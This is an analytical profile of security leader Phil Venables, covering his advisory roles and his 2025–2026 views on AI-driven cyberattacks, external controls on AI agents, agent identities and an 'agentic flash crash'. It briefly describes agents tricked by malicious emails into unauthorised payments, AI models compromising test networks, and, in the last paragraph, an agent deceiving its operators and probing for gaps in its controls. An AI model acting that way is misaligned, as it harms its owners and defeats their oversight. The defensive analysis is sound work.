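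An appendix to the same report is the clearest link between Venables and PCAST's work on AI. PCAST expected hostile states and criminals to use AI to plan multi-step attacks at an unprecedented pace. It advised defenders to adopt AI quickly and not to rely solely on keeping the technology away from attackers. It also recommended a dedicated study of the capabilities of AI and, separately, those of adversaries, because the work required skills beyond those of agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security.

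Venables told the FDD audience that defenders could run AI over the Observatory's map to find possible multi-step attacks before their adversaries did. Horvitz said AI was a large part of why he had wanted the Observatory. He had also testified to the Senate on AI and cybersecurity in 2022, so he may have contributed more to the appendix than Venables did.

PCAST also had a working group on generative AI, and in 2024 it published a report on the use of AI in research. Venables's part in either is unclear. The whole council approves PCAST's reports, so his membership doesn't mean he wrote them.

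### Other advisory posts

The White House biography from his time on the council lists four other posts:

- He sat on the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board of NIST, the standards agency whose Cybersecurity Framework he had praised to the Senate. The board advises the government on the security and privacy of federal computer systems.
- He was a "distinguished expert" for the Science of Security programme at the National Security Agency (NSA), which supports basic research into what makes systems secure.
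- He was on the board of New York University's Tandon School of Engineering.
- He was also on the board of the Volatility and Risk Institute at the university's business school, which studies financial and other risks.

The working group consulted several staff at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, but the biography mentions no post there.

He seems to have kept the engineering school post. The school's page on him is undated, but it describes him as a partner at Ballistic Ventures, which he joined in April 2025. It is less clear whether he still holds the NIST, NSA and business school posts.

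## Investor, adviser and commentator on AI security since 2025

Venables joined Ballistic Ventures as a venture partner in April 2025 and is now a partner there. By mid-2026 he was also a senior adviser at Warburg Pincus, working on private equity investments, which usually means buying into larger, more established companies.

He already had several outside posts when he joined Ballistic. SecurityWeek's *Former Google Cloud CISO Phil Venables Joins Ballistic Ventures* listed roles at HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outside hackers to report flaws; Interos, which tracks supply-chain risks; and Veza, which helps companies control who can reach their data. He also sat on an advisory committee at MITRE.

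His publisher's current biography still lists his seats at MITRE and on NIST's Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, but mentions none of the three companies. He may have left them, or the publisher may have kept the list short. His advisory role at Google may also have ended. The Silver Bullet Security Podcast still introduced him as an adviser to Google Cloud in 2026, but by about June another podcast listed Google only among his past jobs.

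### Craft and industry

IT Revolution will publish his book, *Scaling Security*, on 23 February 2027. According to the publisher, it argues that skilled security teams fall behind because they work like artisans while the organisations they protect keep getting bigger and more complicated.

Venables explained the distinction in a keynote in the autumn of 2025, reported in SC Media's *ISC2 Security Congress*. An artisanal programme grows piece by piece, so no two organisations have the same one. An industrial programme uses common tools, metrics and standards, and staff can rebuild it quickly after a disaster. Even skilled staff cannot protect systems they don't know about, and Venables had heard of one organisation that found 3,000 forgotten, unpatched servers and another that had misplaced a data centre.

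He also told the audience about a directory server that took three years to replace. This sounds a lot like the 18-month encryption change he had described to tl;dr sec a few months earlier, and if it was the same project, one of the figures is wrong.

The book has seven "pillars". One is leading indicators, which he had promoted at PCAST. Another is to concentrate on the 20% of work that matters most. As an example, he told tl;dr sec that he thought roughly 80% of the risk in open-source software came from 20% of the packages, or perhaps fewer. He praised the Alpha-Omega project for starting with the most widely used packages instead of trying to secure them all.

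### From "overhyped" to "no place to hide"

In the same interview, in spring 2025, Venables said people were "probably overhyping" the use of AI for really advanced attacks. Google had studied how North Korea, Russia, China and Iran were using its public AI tools, and had mostly found them writing better phishing emails and faking voices and videos. He thought companies could counter these mostly without AI, by using logins that phishing emails can't steal and business procedures that a faked voice can't bypass. Attackers were not yet using AI intensively to find new kinds of flaws or chain attacks together, but he expected them to do so eventually.

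By the autumn he was warning of a "wall of vulnerabilities" from AI, though he firmly believed that AI gave defenders a structural advantage. He also returned to his older idea of the cloud as a digital immune system, saying that "an attacker only gets to spend their attack once" if the system works automatically and worldwide.

He sounded more worried in Curiouser & Curiouser's *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*, a podcast interview recorded soon after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. He saw the many newly discovered flaws as a problem, but was more concerned that attackers were using AI to industrialise their work.

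His argument starts from the fact that attackers have always had more targets than time. Suppose a gang has the staff to break into ten companies a year, and a thousand companies have weak enough defences. The other 990 escape by luck. If AI lets the gang run 100 times as many attacks, the top of the range Venables suggested, it can reach all thousand, even if none of the attacks is clever. It can also keep trying a company until it finds the one system that is badly set up.

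Venables did not exactly reverse his position, since he was talking about sophistication in 2025 and mostly about volume in 2026. But he slightly oversimplified the history when he told Curiouser & Curiouser that everybody in security had been seeing AI's profound effect on finding and chaining flaws for a year or so before Anthropic's Mythos model made headlines. That period began around the time he was calling advanced use by attackers overhyped. He could reconcile the two statements by saying that the models had the ability before attackers used it much.

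Venables was more hopeful about new software. He predicted that code written by AI would end up with fewer flaws per line than code written by people. But he told the Silver Bullet podcast to expect 1,000 times as much software, maybe more. If that code had a tenth as many flaws per line, companies would still have 100 times as many flaws to deal with.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published the most useful evidence on his claim about volume. At the start of November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. Experts had by then seen a surge in the discovery of flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,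 warns cyber chief*.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had suffered attacks from AI agents running on software designed to test defences. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses and used no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

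This is close to what Venables predicted in June. It also fits the NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in which the agency expected AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals. But "a marked rise" could mean that attacks have grown tenfold or by a third, so Venables's figure of 10 to 100 times remains a guess.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, made the best case against this kind of alarm in September 2026, in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. He pointed out that automated attacks are decades old. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm infected almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. A blank server connected to the internet today will probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated attack attempts each day. By this account, weak organisations have long been unable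 to count on going unnoticed.

However, Hutchins also explained where attackers still rely on people. In a typical ransomware attack on a company, automated tools get the attacker into one computer, and then a human operator hunts for passwords and moves through the network. That labour limits how many companies a gang can ransom, so Venables's argument is strongest here. Hutchins thought a simple script could do most of this work, and that attackers hadn't bothered because they were already winning.

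He was also unimpressed by the models. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview, then widely considered the best hacking model, on a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. Hutchins estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers.

That evidence has aged quickly. On 1 December the NCSC told all organisations to rethink their risk in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had just solved the institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A test result doesn't show that criminals are using such models, but it makes it risky to rely on the models being bad at hacking. Hutchins's claim that attackers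 had mostly ignored generative AI also looks weaker after the rise the NCSC reported that autumn.

Hutchins and Venables mostly agree on what companies should do. Both want them to get the basics right, which for Venables include strong authentication, divided networks and giving each user only the access they need. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* gives similar advice, and also recommends rehearsing several serious incidents in the same week. But it tells companies to automate because they "cannot outwork machine-speed threats", which is the sort of language Hutchins objects to.

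### Does restricting models help?

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Venables told Curiouser & Curiouser that anybody who felt safer because of such restrictions would be disappointed. Other models had similar abilities, he said, and open models, which anyone can download and run, would increasingly have them too. He added that weaker models had also discovered many of the flaws Mythos found.

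This last point is weaker than it sounds, because they did so "after the fact", and a flaw is much easier to find once you know that a particular program contains one. After finding a flaw, an attacker also has to write code that exploits it. Even a temporary restriction could give software companies time to fix flaws before attackers caught up.

The NCSC's November report supports him better. The attackers it described used cheap open models or bought access to better ones from illegal resellers. Restricting the best model would have done little to stop either practice.

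### His stake in AI defence

Venables has a financial interest in part of this debate. When Curiouser & Curiouser asked how AI was helping security teams, he named several companies that Ballistic has backed:

- Armadin, founded by Kevin Mandia, uses AI agents to attack a customer's systems continuously and find the gaps.
- Above Security uses them to look for threats from a company's own staff.
- BreachRx helps companies manage incidents and disclose them.
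- ArmorCode, which he mentioned later, combines reports of flaws with a map of the organisation to show what to fix first.

He argued that most companies want this kind of protection but can't afford the staff, and that agents make it affordable. This is plausible, but Ballistic gains if listeners believe it, and he offered no results from customers. Hutchins is sceptical of a related product, AI that replaces the analysts who watch for break-ins. He argued that a faster alert helps little if the company then takes half an hour to act on it, since the average attacker in 2025 needed only 29 minutes to move beyond the first computer.

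Venables didn't hide the connection, and he told the same audience that they needed more than AI to defend against AI. The investments also seem unlikely to explain his change of tone, because he was already working with Ballistic when he called advanced AI attacks overhyped.

### Controls outside the agent

Venables's advice on AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools, begins with their unreliability. If you ask a model the same question ten times, it may not give the right answer every time. That is too unreliable for a bank's payments or a hospital's critical systems, which need fixed rules.

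He concluded that companies should put the rules outside the agent, where the model's mistakes can't change them. For example, a bank can program its payments system to reject any transfer above £10,000 that lacks a second approval. If the agent misreads an invoice or obeys a malicious email and tries to send £50,000, the payments system will still reject the transfer. Companies already do the same with their staff, adding access controls and audits because training doesn't always work.

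Venables calls this "shift down". Security teams have talked for years about "shifting left", which means dealing with security earlier in a project, further left on the usual timeline. Venables supports that but wants more of the controls in the shared platform, so that every program running on it inherits them. For instance, a framework might protect against SQL injection without the developer writing any extra code.

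Shifting down matters even more for agents because companies often buy them instead of building them. A buyer can't shift left on a product that another company has already built, but it can control what the agent can access after deploying it.

He compared these controls to circuit breakers in high-frequency trading, where a bank's algorithms buy and sell faster than any person can follow. The bank runs separate checks that block an algorithm if it goes wrong. These checks have to be independent because an algorithm with a faulty model of the market can't be relied on to detect its own errors.

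Venables said critical processes need "absolute determinism", but an outside rule only limits what the agent may do and doesn't determine which permitted action it will take. If the agent pays £900 to the wrong supplier, and both suppliers are on the approved list, the payments system will let the payment through. A company can add more rules, such as matching each payment to an order, but somebody has to think of them first.

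When a system keeps blocking the same agent, staff need to find out whether the agent is misbehaving or somebody gave it the wrong permissions. If the agent was bought from a supplier, they also need a way to tell the supplier, and Venables said nobody had worked out how to do that yet.

### Three kinds of identity

A system can only enforce permissions if it knows who is asking. Venables described three ways to give an agent an identity:

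| Identity | How it works | A possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated | The agent acts for a person, with permissions that person has passed on | Booking a manager's travel |
| Its own | The agent has permissions for its role in a business process | Matching invoices to orders |
| Ephemeral | The system creates an identity for one small task and then deletes it | Reading a single file for another agent |

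The choice affects how much damage a mistake can do. If the manager can approve salaries and passes on all her permissions, a travel agent tricked by a malicious email can approve salaries too. An ephemeral identity is much safer in this respect, but the company may have to create and track thousands of them a day.

Venables did not claim to have a finished design. He told the Silver Bullet podcast that everybody agrees "we should do agent security" but nobody really knows what it means. He compared the situation to the early commercial internet, when companies had browsers, servers and firewalls but no settled way of connecting them. An agent also depends on its stored memory and on "skills", files of instructions that somebody has to check.

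He also accepted that people can't review all the code that agents write, so he would reserve human review for the most critical parts, such as the code that signs a bank's largest payments. Other agents could check the rest if they were independent enough. That is a demanding condition, since two agents built on the same model may well miss the same mistake.

### A billion agents and one wrong price

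Venables told the Silver Bullet podcast in 2026 that he expected the first "agentic flash crash" in about 12 months, if not sooner. In a stock market flash crash, prices collapse within minutes as automated traders react to one another. In the version Venables described, a website posts the wrong price and a billion AI agents rush to buy.

Suppose a shop mistakenly lists 500 laptops worth £1,000 each at £10 each. A person might notice and tell a few friends. But if a billion agents are watching for bargains and only one in a thousand places an order, the shop gets a million orders. If it honours the first 500, it loses £495,000 and has to cancel the other 999,500. If its system has already confirmed every order and it must deliver them all, it loses £990 million.

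No agent did anything wrong. Each bought a cheap laptop for an owner who wanted one, and a £50 spending limit on every agent would not have prevented the purchases. The shop could have stopped them with a circuit breaker, such as a rule that pauses sales when a price drops by more than half. This is a good example of shift down because the rule works without the shop knowing anything about the agents.

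The trouble is harder to stop once it spreads. Rival shops' agents may match the £10 price, and the buyers' agents may start reselling laptops they will never receive. Nobody can halt trading across the whole internet the way a stock exchange can halt it for everyone, so each company has to rely on its own circuit breaker and hope that the others have one.

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (Schneier on Security, November 2025) had made the same comparison. It warned of a cascade in which millions or billions of agents, each doing what it should, "inadvertently collude in ways nobody could predict".

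### Old principles and new surprises

Venables finds it hard to reconcile this prediction with his main advice. He told Curiouser & Curiouser that AI risk is "not necessarily new from a first-principles perspective". He said it comes down to managing software, data, operational risk and access, which companies have done for decades, and in another interview he added constant testing, because AI systems can drift after release. If people stick to first principles, he said, "everything will be fine". A few minutes later he was talking about trillions of agents "wired together in unpredictable ways" and asking who knew what risks would emerge.

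His two views are partly compatible. The old principles cover how a company limits its own agents, while most of the surprises he expects come from agents belonging to different companies. Limits are also most useful when behaviour is unpredictable, since a payment cap works whatever the reason for the payment.

But it does not follow that "everything will be fine." Venables compared agents to smartphones, whose early critics worried about many risks but did not foresee those of the social media and gig work that phones made possible. Perfect security on every phone would not have prevented those risks. He also said on the Silver Bullet podcast that "you can't control a complex system" and can only nudge it, a much more modest claim than his promise to Curiouser & Curiouser.

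He went further in the Silver Bullet interview, saying he intuitively expected artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) to emerge from many agents interacting, much as an anthill does things no single ant can. He gave no evidence for this and did not say what it would mean for security.

When Venables talks in these 2026 interviews about an agent going off the rails, he means something like a faulty trading algorithm. Neither interview deals with AI that deliberately deceives its operators, or with a catastrophe on the scale some AI researchers fear. His outside controls would still restrict an agent working against its owner, but such an agent might also look for gaps in them, as human attackers do.
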